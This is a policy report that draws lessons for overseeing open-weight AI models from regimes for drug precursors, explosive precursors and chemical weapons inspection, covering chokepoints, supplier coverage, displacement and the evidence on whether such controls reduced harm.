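# Overseeing dangerous capabilities when producers are many: lessons from chemicals, synthetic DNA and pathogen laboratories for open-weight AI

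## Why does the number of producers matter for oversight?

Many useful things are dual-use, meaning they serve legitimate purposes but can also do serious harm. A chemical that factories buy by the tonne may also be a precursor, a substance used to make a drug, an explosive or a weapon. Researchers order synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, but the same service could in principle supply part of a dangerous virus. Universities and hospitals keep stocks of pathogens to study disease. For decades governments have tried to limit the harmful uses of such goods while preserving the useful ones, through control lists, permits, inspections and requirements to check customers. Artificial intelligence now poses the same problem, which is especially difficult for models that anyone can download and alter.

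How far such measures get depends a good deal on how many parties can supply the capability. Advanced AI chips are at one extreme. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the fast memory, and TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% of advanced fabrication, based on Epoch AI's figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants to monitor at fewer than 20. Such a step is a chokepoint, meaning that most routes to the harm pass through it and few enough parties control it that governments can supervise them all. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that tracking would become much harder if production spread to more firms. Production of precursors, DNA and pathogens spread to many parties long ago.

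### What changes when producers are many

Inspection takes more staff time when there are more producers. At the end of 2024, 5,072 industrial facilities were open to inspection under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2025), the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's inspectors visited 200 of them that year, including 11 of the 28 sites that handle the most tightly controlled chemicals (39%) but only 137 of the 4,441 plants in the broadest category (3%). At that pace, visiting every facility once would take about 25 years. The 200 visits took 2,223 inspector-days. Visiting every facility each year, with the same effort per type of site, would take roughly 45,000, about twenty times as many. The register of facilities also needs upkeep. More than half of the visits ended with a recommendation to add information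 to the declarations, and three were to plants that were not open to inspection but had been declared incorrectly.

Oversight also depends on the weakest supplier, because a buyer with bad intentions needs only one seller. Suppose that 95% of sellers check their customers and would turn this buyer away. A buyer who tries ten sellers at random still has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%, of reaching at least one that does not check, and a buyer who knows which sellers don't check can go straight to one. Raising coverage, the share of suppliers that actually apply a control, from 50% to 95% therefore burdens many honest sellers and may still not hinder a determined buyer. States can be weak suppliers too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that export controls stop working when states compete by loosening their own standards.

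Even an effective control may cause displacement, the shift of activity to goods, sellers or places that the control does not reach. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND, describes a well-documented case, American policy on encryption. For about two decades, until the late 1990s, the US government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the strong ones. The policy very likely limited the spread of strong encryption. But motivated users, probably the people the security services worried about, still got hold of it, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost market share to competitors in countries without such rules.

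The restrictions also harmed lawful users. They slowed the adoption of strong encryption inside the United States, and engineers wrote deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, which caused security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. Restrictions on dual-use goods usually work this way. Offenders are a tiny fraction of the buyers, so lawful buyers face nearly all the forms, delays and refusals.

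It is harder to say how much displacement to expect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that closing access to downloadable AI models, on its own, would push the problem into places that are less visible and harder to govern. But it also acknowledges that export controls work reasonably well on material, traceable goods. Encryption is software, so its history may be a poor guide to controlling chemicals.

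### How a control can work

The most obvious way for a control to work is denial, which keeps a product from people who would misuse it. Deterrence leaves the product available but makes a would-be offender expect arrest. Monitoring lets an authority see what is happening while there is still time to act, as when a seller reports an odd order and the police visit the customer. Tracing comes after the event, when investigators use sales records to find out who bought a substance.

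Gaps in coverage affect denial, deterrence, monitoring and tracing unequally. Denial fails if even one supplier sells without asking questions. Deterrence can still work when many suppliers do so, provided that buyers cannot tell which ones report to the police, though it does little against people who do not care what happens to them afterwards. A 3% yearly chance of inspection, for example, will not physically prevent a chemical plant from doing anything, but it may deter a company with a business to lose. Monitoring may need only one alert seller, since the report of a refused order is useful even if the buyer later succeeds elsewhere. Tracing helps with any purchase that left a record. A regime that fails at denial can therefore still be worth having, and its defenders ought to say which of the four they claim it achieves.

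The legal duties behind these mechanisms differ in who must do what, and when. Registration requires people to tell an authority who they are and what they hold or release. Licensing requires them to get the authority's permission before acting. British law on toxic chemicals uses both. Officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year, and anyone who wants to produce, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals must first obtain a licence, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Customer screening requires sellers to check who a buyer or user is and whether the stated purpose is legitimate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes checking the identity, intent and pattern of use of customers who want access to large amounts of computing power.

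The choice between registration, licensing and screening matters more when there are many producers. Adding producers to a register takes little work, but the register stops nobody unless someone reads it and acts on it. Under licensing, officials can refuse an applicant, but they must decide every application, so they have to keep the list of licensed activities short or hire a lot of staff. Screening is easier to expand than either, because each new seller does its own checking. But sellers lose money on every sale they refuse, so the authority has to find out which of them are really checking.

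### Telling harmful uses from harmless ones

Factors other than the number of producers also make oversight hard. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why states have agreed to limit some military technologies and not others, even though almost all of them have civilian uses.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether both versions come from the same production process, how their owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state needs close inspection to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspection reveals too much, because inspectors checking one item also see much else, including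 trade secrets. States need enough information to detect a violation, without disclosing so much that the agreement makes them less safe.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 arms technologies, some in more than one period, and sorted the resulting 29 cases by these two properties.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the economy or the military |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement: long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreement possible with limited inspection or none: warships, aircraft |
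| Military use hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

Long-range rockets illustrate this mechanism because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The Americans could now tell them apart from a distance, so they dropped the demand for inspections, and the two sides signed limits on missiles. Relations between the superpowers had also changed, so it is difficult to say how much the ability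 to tell the rockets apart contributed to the agreement.

Chemicals and biotechnology, the fields the older regimes cover, fall in different cells. Vaynman and Volpe count chemical technology among the hard-to-distinguish cases with few uses, because chemical weapons had only a narrow place in armies. The civilian chemical industry, however, has uses throughout the economy, and companies pressed for limits on inspection during the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations to protect their trade secrets. Biotechnology has been in the dead zone since 1953, and its treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

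The two political scientists expect "insurmountable challenges" for AI because military systems will look like civilian ones and states will not let rivals examine algorithms that run through their whole economy. They base this forecast, which appears in their conclusion, on their theory, and AI was not among the cases they coded. They suggest that states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities, though they admit that a response would then come only after the damage.

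The framework is about rival states, and only part of it applies to a government overseeing its own firms. The detection problem applies in full, because an official reviewing an order for a common chemical can no more tell its purpose from the label than a foreign inspector could. Disclosure is a milder problem at home, where the inspector does not work for an enemy, although firms still worry about competitors. Vaynman and Volpe do not treat the number of producers as a separate variable, but integration comes close to it. They measure integration partly by cost, and a technology that is cheap to adopt soon has many owners.

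### What earlier comparisons with AI found

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in five arrangements between states: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Its leading conclusion is that an agreement needs verification. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff from 1973 to 1991. The convention had no inspectors, and the West learned of the programme's scope from defectors.

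Verification was not always enough. Syria joined the chemical convention, which gave inspectors real powers, in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and Russian vetoes in the UN Security Council then shielded it from consequences. The biological case is more relevant to the number of producers. When the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol in 2001, it objected partly that a violator could hide the work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". If laboratories are so common that a treaty cannot require all of them to declare themselves, inspecting the declared ones gives little assurance that countries are complying.

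Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Only the nuclear case mainly involves states. Vermeer concludes from this history that physical things are far easier to govern than knowledge or software, and that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends on controlling the distribution of model weights. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to develop, Vermeer prefers the approach biologists took to genetic engineering, in which researchers and trusted public bodies work out shared norms, and warns against repeating the controls placed on encryption.

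Norms also seem to weaken as the number of people who must follow them grows. In the 1970s, researchers voluntarily halted certain experiments on recombinant DNA, and by all accounts everybody complied. About 140 people attended the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, that settled the terms for resuming. By 2018 the field was much larger and had more money in it. That year, a scientist in China announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in defiance of national rules and repeated warnings. Other researchers knew of the work and did not stop it.

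Both comparisons leave out ordinary commercial suppliers. Wasil and colleagues deal with promises between governments. Vermeer discusses private firms and scientists, but none of the four cases is a regime in which large numbers of sellers must know their customers, or laboratories must account for what they keep. Precursor controls, DNA screening and pathogen registers are regimes of that kind, and they have been running long enough to have a track record.

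### Open-weight models and five questions

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. The OECD's *AI openness* uses the example of OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, released as open-weight models in August 2025. The original developer is the organisation that trains a model from scratch, not the many people who modify it afterwards. A host is a company that stores model files for download or runs models for others on its own computers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* stresses that nobody can contain the weights once they are published.

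To compare such models with chemicals, DNA and pathogens, it helps to put the same questions to every regime:

1. What is controlled? It may be a substance, a sale, a laboratory, a person or a file, and the answer settles whether an official can find the thing, count it and take it away.
2. Who must act? A duty may fall on the maker, the seller, the buyer or an official, and some of them lose money by carrying it out.
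3. What share of suppliers is covered? The law's reach on paper is one figure, and the number of suppliers who in fact comply is another, usually smaller and harder to come by.
4. What happened to the harm? Counts of refused orders or seized goods show activity. The test is whether there were fewer deaths, attacks or accidents than there would otherwise have been, once displacement is taken into account. For AI the matching notion is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.
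5. What did the control cost? Public budgets are the easy part to count. Research that nobody did, customers whom sellers wrongly turned away and firms that left the market belong in the sum as well.

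## Do controls on drug precursors work?

Governments have restricted trade in drug precursors since the late 1980s. Economists and public health researchers have measured what happened to drug prices, hospital admissions and illegal laboratories after particular rules took effect.

### From the treaty to the shop counter

The international rules on drug precursors come from Article 12 of the UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, adopted in 1988. (Separate regimes cover precursors of explosives and chemical weapons.) Governments must monitor international trade in the chemicals listed in the convention's two tables, and manufacturers and traders must report suspicious orders for them. For chemicals in Table I, the exporting state must also notify the importing state before each shipment leaves, if the importing state has asked for this. The notice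 must give the exporter, the importer, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected date and point of entry.

Governments add chemicals to the tables by voting in the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs. Before a vote, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) assesses how much lawful industry depends on the chemical and how easily drug makers could replace it. INCB's thirteen members sit in a personal capacity, and its main job is to monitor whether governments comply with the drug treaties, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026).

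Governments send the notices through PEN Online, a system that INCB launched in 2006 and that only national authorities can use. Officials in the importing country check the buyer, and if they object, the exporting country can hold the goods. In March 2025 authorities used the system to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make more than a ton of the drug, three months after the chemical was added to the treaty's list. Governments monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments this way in 2025 (UN News, 2026). But the system depends on officials reading the notices, and INCB reports that recipients viewed 85% of the about 500,000 sent since the launch, leaving roughly 75,000 unopened.

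National laws put the duties on sellers. In the United States, an Act of 1988 made wholesalers keep records of their sales of listed chemicals, which investigators could examine. A second Act, in 1993, made dealers in the most sensitive chemicals register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and brought some tablets under the rules. Acts of 1996 and 2000 lowered the sale size that triggered the rules. Each of these laws exempted some form of product, and illegal drug makers switched to it. By 2004 many small methamphetamine laboratories relied on cold medicines from ordinary shops, so the states, and then Congress, extended the controls to sales of these medicines in shops.

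The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 applies to every shop that sells cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine precursor. Since April 2006 it has limited each customer to nine grams of pseudoephedrine a month. Since September 2006 shops have also had to keep the product out of customers' reach, check each buyer's identity and record the sale in a logbook. Oregon went further and required a prescription in 2006, as did Mississippi in 2010 (*Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*). Cashiers and pharmacists therefore do the screening, and it covers every buyer, including those who only want to treat a blocked nose.

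### Closing a few large suppliers

Ten years before the counter rules, the DEA had targeted wholesalers. Between May and December 1995, its agents seized more than 25 tonnes of methamphetamine precursors from three companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Records from one case indicated that a single manufacturer had bought about 191 tonnes in 17 months. Production was just as concentrated further up the supply chain. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the *Oregonian* newspaper, reports that only nine factories in the world made the two key ingredients.

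Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, traced what happened to the methamphetamine market after the government's action in mid-1995.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
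| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

Few drug policies have produced changes this abrupt, and the timing makes chance an unlikely explanation. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray note in their systematic review, *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, which counts against a general shift in drug use or hospital practice. It is harder to tell which measure was responsible. New federal rules on precursor sales took effect in the same year. Another study in the review attributes a fall in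 purity of 68 percentage points to those rules, and Dobkin and Nicosia attribute an almost identical fall to the action against suppliers. The two studies are probably measuring the same fall.

A fall that lasts 18 months can still prevent a good deal of harm. If admissions dropped by half at once and then recovered steadily over the 18 months, the action prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months.

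Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the DEA's success in 1995 to "a highly concentrated input supply market" (quoted in Adam Shostack's blog post *It's hard to change a market*). They warned that that success might be hard to repeat for drugs with less centralised supply, such as cocaine and heroin.

### Limits at every counter

The retail laws test the opposite approach, in which thousands of sellers each apply a small restriction. Thirty-five states passed such laws at different dates between 2004 and 2006, which allowed a better comparison than the single event of 1995. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, compared monthly changes in outcomes between states that had adopted limits and states that had not yet done so. Their method removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of nationwide trends.

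The number of laboratories that police discovered fell by 36%, or about five a month in an average state, from about 14. Small and medium-sized laboratories accounted for most of the decline. The estimated fall for the largest ones was 22% and was not statistically significant. Police find only some of the laboratories that exist, so a change in policing could distort the count. The true fall was probably larger than the recorded one, because some police departments visited people whose names kept appearing in the shops' logbooks, which probably helped them find more of the remaining laboratories. Dobkin and colleagues calculate that if the true number of laboratories halved while the chance of discovering each one rose by a tenth, the recorded fall would be only 45%.

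Methamphetamine use did not fall when the number of laboratories did. Surveys were too infrequent to use, so the three economists used the share of drug tests that were positive among employees and among hospital patients. Both measures closely track survey estimates of methamphetamine use across states. The estimated effect on workplace tests was essentially zero, and precise enough to make a change of more than a tenth unlikely. The workplace data end in April 2006, too early to cover a full year in the states that adopted controls late. The hospital data run to the end of 2007 and are less precise, but also show no significant change. The price stayed close to its earlier average of $49 a gram, and purity, if anything, rose.

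The likely reason is that small domestic laboratories were never the main source. The DEA estimated that domestic producers with a capacity below ten pounds, including these laboratories, supplied 35% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004. Larger producers, mostly in Mexico, made up the loss. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the southwestern border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico by 35%.

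GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that methamphetamine laboratory incidents fell nationwide through 2007, then partly rebounded after producers changed how they obtained and used the medicine. Mississippi's prescription rule later cut laboratory seizures by a further 50% to 77%, depending on the study. But Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence that the rule affected prices, and they think methamphetamine use probably changed little.

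The retail laws also placed a greater burden on legitimate shops and customers than the wholesale ones did. Dobkin and colleagues point out that earlier federal rules had largely spared these groups, but leave estimating the new burden to later work. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether the laws were worth it, even if they closed laboratories.

### The wider record

Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective. Both closures of rogue suppliers worked, as did five of the ten rules on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 rules on retail sales did. The first closure was the American one in 1995. The second was of a pharmaceutical company in Mexico in 2007, after which admissions for methamphetamine treatment there fell 56%.

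The tally of 23 failures out of 37 is too rough to serve as a failure rate for precursor control in general. A rule counts as effective if it reduced the number of laboratories, even if drug use stayed the same, and the collapse of 1995 is counted twice, once for the supplier's closure and once for the new federal rules. The review classes the 2005 Act as ineffective because laboratory seizures did not change in Oregon and Mississippi, which already had their own limits. But a study of 32 states, also in the review, attributes a 33% fall in seizures of small laboratories to the federal purchase limits.

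How long the effects lasted is more informative. Methamphetamine markets typically recovered within four months to two years. The American heroin market took two to five years to recover from the 1989 rules, and the effects of a 2006 rule on one chemical used in cocaine production were still visible at least seven years later. Dobkin and Nicosia expected the reverse, based on the structure of supply. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that heroin and cocaine producers cannot easily move their production or replace the chemicals they use, whereas methamphetamine producers can do both. If so, a chokepoint depends on how badly illegal producers need what the suppliers sell, as well as on the number of suppliers.

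After the 2006 rule, the US price of cocaine doubled and the share of people reporting cocaine use in the past year fell by 32%. These changes are large enough to invite doubt that one rule on one chemical caused them. The reviewers ask for confirmation and propose a sensible test, which is to look at other countries that get their cocaine from South America. If the rule disrupted production, their markets should show the same shock.

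The review has other gaps. Twenty of the 26 studies come from the United States, and 23 concern methamphetamine. None looks closely at how strictly officials enforced the rules, so a weak result could reflect either a bad rule or lax enforcement.

### Across borders and off the list

Many of the failures occurred because production or the buying of precursors moved across borders. In one study in the review, Freylejer and Orr (2023) estimate that controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Imports then rose from about 60% of the market near the Mexican border to between 75% and 85%. This substitution cancelled 62% to 83% of the price increase that the controls would otherwise have caused. When the Czech Republic tightened its retail rules in 2009, neither arrests nor poisonings that needed hospital treatment fell. Researchers who studied the change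 suggest that more organised groups took over the trade and bought their precursors in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

Who ends up producing the drug may matter as much as how much they produce. A rule that stops people making it for themselves and their friends can leave the market to suppliers with better contacts, more money and more experience of avoiding the police.

Drug makers can also switch chemicals without relocating. Some start from an unlisted substance one step earlier in the synthesis. Others use "designer precursors", which are created specifically to fall outside the law and often have no legitimate use. In both cases the controls still restrict the listed chemical, but the producer no longer needs to buy it. Martinez (2026), in *Why China's Chemical Curbs Barely Dent Mexico's Fentanyl Supply*, blames this kind of substitution for the limited effect of Chinese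 export controls on precursors bound for North America.

Regulators who list each substitute as it appears will always be late, so they have begun to list related chemicals as a group. INCB (2025) reports that in 2024 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs put two fentanyl precursors and 16 precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants under international control. The 16 belong to two chemical families, and their listing covered close relatives that producers might have turned to next. Group listing does little harm when the chemicals have no lawful use, but it is much harder to justify for a family that includes common industrial materials.

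For chemicals outside the treaty's tables, INCB relies on voluntary arrangements. INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted* describes a special surveillance list of unlisted chemicals that illicit drug makers are known to use, a lighter version of the shipment notice system for these chemicals, and a channel through which authorities exchange incident reports. Only governments can see the surveillance list. This keeps traffickers from reading it, but chemical sellers learn what to watch for only if their own governments tell them. More than 100 companies in 19 sectors share information with governments through another INCB programme, a small number compared with all the firms that make, sell or ship chemicals.

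National and EU lists keep growing too. The European Commission brought nine more drug precursors under control in 2026, according to ISSUP's *Emerging substances*, a news page for people who work on drug problems. In September 2026 China raised the number of chemicals that need a permit for export to the United States, Mexico and Canada from 16 to 18, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). A separate list of 41 chemicals applies to exports to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exporters don't need these permits to send the listed chemicals to other countries, so the controls also depend on those countries preventing re-export.

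### Is it only displacement?

Sceptics conclude that precursor controls merely move the problem around. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* cites, as a sign of futility, a federal assessment that methamphetamine had reached its highest purity and lowest price since 2005 despite restrictions on both sides of the Mexican border. But comparing one year with another does not show what would have happened without the restrictions. The retail studies do make that comparison, and they come to much the same conclusion about drug use, finding that limits on over-the-counter sales did not achieve their purpose of reducing methamphetamine consumption.

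Having fewer laboratories is still a benefit. Illegal laboratories catch fire, explode and contaminate their surroundings, as the Congressional Research Service's *Methamphetamine* explains, and this harms neighbours who may have no involvement with drugs. A drop of five discovered laboratories per state per month across 35 states comes to about 2,100 fewer a year. Some of the harm, however, moved to people who live near laboratories in Mexico. Dobkin and colleagues did not measure the harm there, so their results show a local improvement but not whether total harm fell.

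Delay also has some value, and the 1995 action is the best evidence for this. The people it kept out of hospital that year benefited even though the market later recovered. Drug harm accumulates day by day, so every month of shortage prevents some of it. Delay is less useful against a single catastrophic act. Someone who needs only one successful purchase can do the same damage six months later, unless the police or the potential victims have made use of the delay.

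Synthetic opioids caused 74,702 overdose deaths in the United States in 2023, but neither sceptics nor defenders of precursor controls can cite a controlled study of how the controls affect these drugs. Giommoni and colleagues found none on fentanyl that met their standards, and the newest intervention in their review dates from 2010, before designer precursors became a major problem. The UN Information Service reports that overdoses from synthetic drugs have recently fallen by 27% in the United States and 17% in Canada, but INCB considers it too early to say whether the decline will last. Precursor controls may have contributed to the decline, but so may many other things, and their effects can't be separated using national totals alone.

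## How are chemicals for explosives and chemical weapons controlled?

A temporary shortage of precursors does less to prevent bombings and gas attacks than to curb the drug trade, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Precursors are also hard to restrict because farms, households and factories use many of them. For explosives, the EU focuses on buyers, while the United States used to focus on sites that hold large stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than either by banning any toxic chemical held for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list.

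### Buyers in Europe, sites in the United States

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, sets different rules for private and professional buyers. Members of the public may not buy, possess or use the most dangerous explosive precursors above set limits. A member state may license individuals to have some of them after considering each applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements. Businesses and farmers can buy these products without a licence, but the seller must check their identity, trade and intended use.

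Anyone can still buy the chemicals on a second list. Sellers of chemicals on either list must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. The European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) explains that this duty applies throughout the supply chain, so it also covers manufacturers and wholesalers who never sell to the public.

The EU tries to keep these chemicals from private buyers, who lose little wherever a safer product does the same job. Businesses depend on the chemicals too heavily for a ban, so the EU relies on monitoring sales to them. A seller who knows the trade may notice a customer who cannot explain an order. The EU rules impose a narrower burden than the American limits on cold medicine.

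American federal rules focused on sites where companies kept large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that by 2023 officials had classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities (7%) as high-risk, mainly because of the types and amounts of chemicals they held. Owners of these sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit each site every two years. This schedule required about 1,600 visits a year, eight times as many as the chemical weapons inspectors make to industry worldwide. It was feasible only because officials had first excluded the other 93% of facilities.

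CFATS expired on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it, and it was still defunct in September 2026. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but opposition in the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). Owners now decide how much security they need, and the government cannot require them to assess their security or fix weaknesses. It still offers voluntary help, but the number of staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years.

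After CFATS ended, companies told GAO that they missed its checks on staff most. The government had been continuously comparing about 500,000 workers and visitors with its terrorist watchlist, which private firms cannot consult. The checks cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar per person. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but the department rejected the idea.

Nobody knows how much the lapse has mattered. Officials believe it increased the risk, but they have not assessed its effects, and they no longer keep the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. Without those records, researchers will find it hard to use the sudden end of a national programme as a natural experiment, the way they used the drug laws.

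### Weak evidence on retail sales

CFATS did little to regulate small purchases in shops. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study by a committee of American experts, found that federal rules covered imports, manufacturing, storage and bulk shipments but left large gaps in the control of retail sales, especially online. The committee sorted 28 precursors into three groups by priority, and every chemical in the top group was on sale online. Online sellers do not meet their customers and often do not know what a purchase is for. Some manufacturers did not know how their products reached online shops.

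The committee compared a ban on sales to private buyers, a licence to purchase, a register of purchases, and the existing rules with more training and reporting. It found no option clearly best. A stricter rule might keep more material from attackers, but it would also prevent more lawful sales and might cause more displacement. The comparison was qualitative, and the committee called for more rigorous analysis before anyone based regulation on it.

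The best evidence on actual controls came from Europe, though the committee called it preliminary. Bans, licences and registers there seemed to have reduced the amount of precursors on the market and helped the authorities investigate suspicious incidents, at some cost to industry and users. These findings concern the EU's 2013 regulation, not the stricter one that replaced it. They cover supply and police work, and do not establish that there were fewer bombings.

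Better data might not settle that last question, because bombings are rare. Suppose a country averages one a year. By chance alone, about one five-year period in eight would have two or fewer bombings instead of the average five, so a fall from five to two after a new law would be weak evidence that the law worked. Economists were able to measure the effects of drug precursor laws because laboratory seizures and drug tests run into the thousands.

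The evidence is firmer that narrow controls lead attackers to switch methods. When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted individual chemicals, the Provisional IRA changed its tactics and kept causing as much damage. The committee therefore advised governments to address several chemicals together. This would still leave other weapons available. Most explosives incidents in the United States involve commercially made explosive materials, and terrorists have also attacked with vehicles, knives and guns.

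Voluntary schemes can reach many sellers. Some trade groups reported that more than 90% of the businesses in their industry took part in their schemes. That figure measures membership, and members may still sell carelessly. European authorities have used mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, to check whether retailers follow the rules, which is a more direct and fairly cheap way to measure coverage.

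### Banning a purpose as well as a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It had 193 member states in November 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were the only countries that were not members.

Under the treaty, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or policing, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers even chemicals invented after the treaty was written. The test of amounts helps investigators, who cannot see an owner's intentions but can compare a stockpile with what the owner's business would need.

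But officials cannot inspect the whole chemical industry for bad intentions, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules. The OPCW's *Background document prepared by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) sets out these schedules, which rank chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and for lawful trade. A fourth group consists of plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals and might be able to switch to weapons work. The shares in the last column are calculated from the OPCW figures for 2024.

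| Group | What it covers | Share of sites inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, developed or used mainly as weapons | 39% |
| Schedules 2 and 3 | Chemicals that can serve in making weapons but have lawful uses; industry makes those in Schedule 3 in large quantities | 9% |
| Other plants | Plants that make unlisted chemicals but may be capable of making weapons material | 3% |

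The lists and the purpose rule make up for each other's weaknesses. Companies and customs officers can check a schedule and know at once whether a chemical has to be declared. But a list is always out of date, as the makers of designer drug precursors have shown. The purpose rule also covers unlisted chemicals, though somebody has to prove the purpose, and the proof often comes only after an attack.

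A rule based on purpose is hard to enforce for tear gas, which police may use but which the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that grenade and soil samples from the front line in Ukraine contained a common tear gas. States must declare the riot control chemicals they hold but need not accept regular inspections of them. The OPCW therefore cannot verify that a state keeps its stocks for policing alone, and its inspectors have no means of preventing the use of tear gas in war.

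### Choosing which plants to visit

Each year governments collect information from their chemical industries and declare it to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit some of the sites to check that it is accurate. For 2023, 88 states declared relevant plants or activities, and 68 met the deadline, according to OPCW (2025). Inspectors made 4,891 visits to industry between 1997 and August 2025. They planned 200 for 2025, 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Reaching 241 would return inspections to the yearly target that member states set in 2014 and that the pandemic interrupted, but inspectors would still visit only a small fraction of the sites each year.

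The treaty's annex on verification therefore sets out how to choose which sites to inspect. Inspectors visit sites that handle Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals as often as the risk at each site warrants. They select from the far more numerous Schedule 3 and unlisted plants at random, so no owner can predict a visit or rule one out. The selection is weighted by what inspectors know about each plant and by the need to spread visits fairly around the world.

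A rough calculation shows that weights can direct more inspections to the riskiest plants without adding visits. In 2024 unlisted plants had on average a little over a 3% chance of a visit, or about 27% over ten years at that rate. Suppose inspectors identified the tenth of these plants best suited to weapons work and gave each of them five times the weight of the others. A plant in that group would then have an 11% chance of a visit each year and a 69% chance over ten years. The chance for an ordinary plant would fall to 2% a year and about 20% over ten years. The inspectors would need good enough information to tell which plants belong in the riskier tenth.

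Politics limits how closely inspections can match risk. The annex caps yearly visits to Schedule 3 and unlisted plants in a country at three plus 5% of the plants the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such plants can therefore receive four visits a year, enough for a fifth of them, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, enough for 2%. The cap spares large industrial countries many visits, but makes a plant's chance of inspection depend partly on how many other plants its country has.

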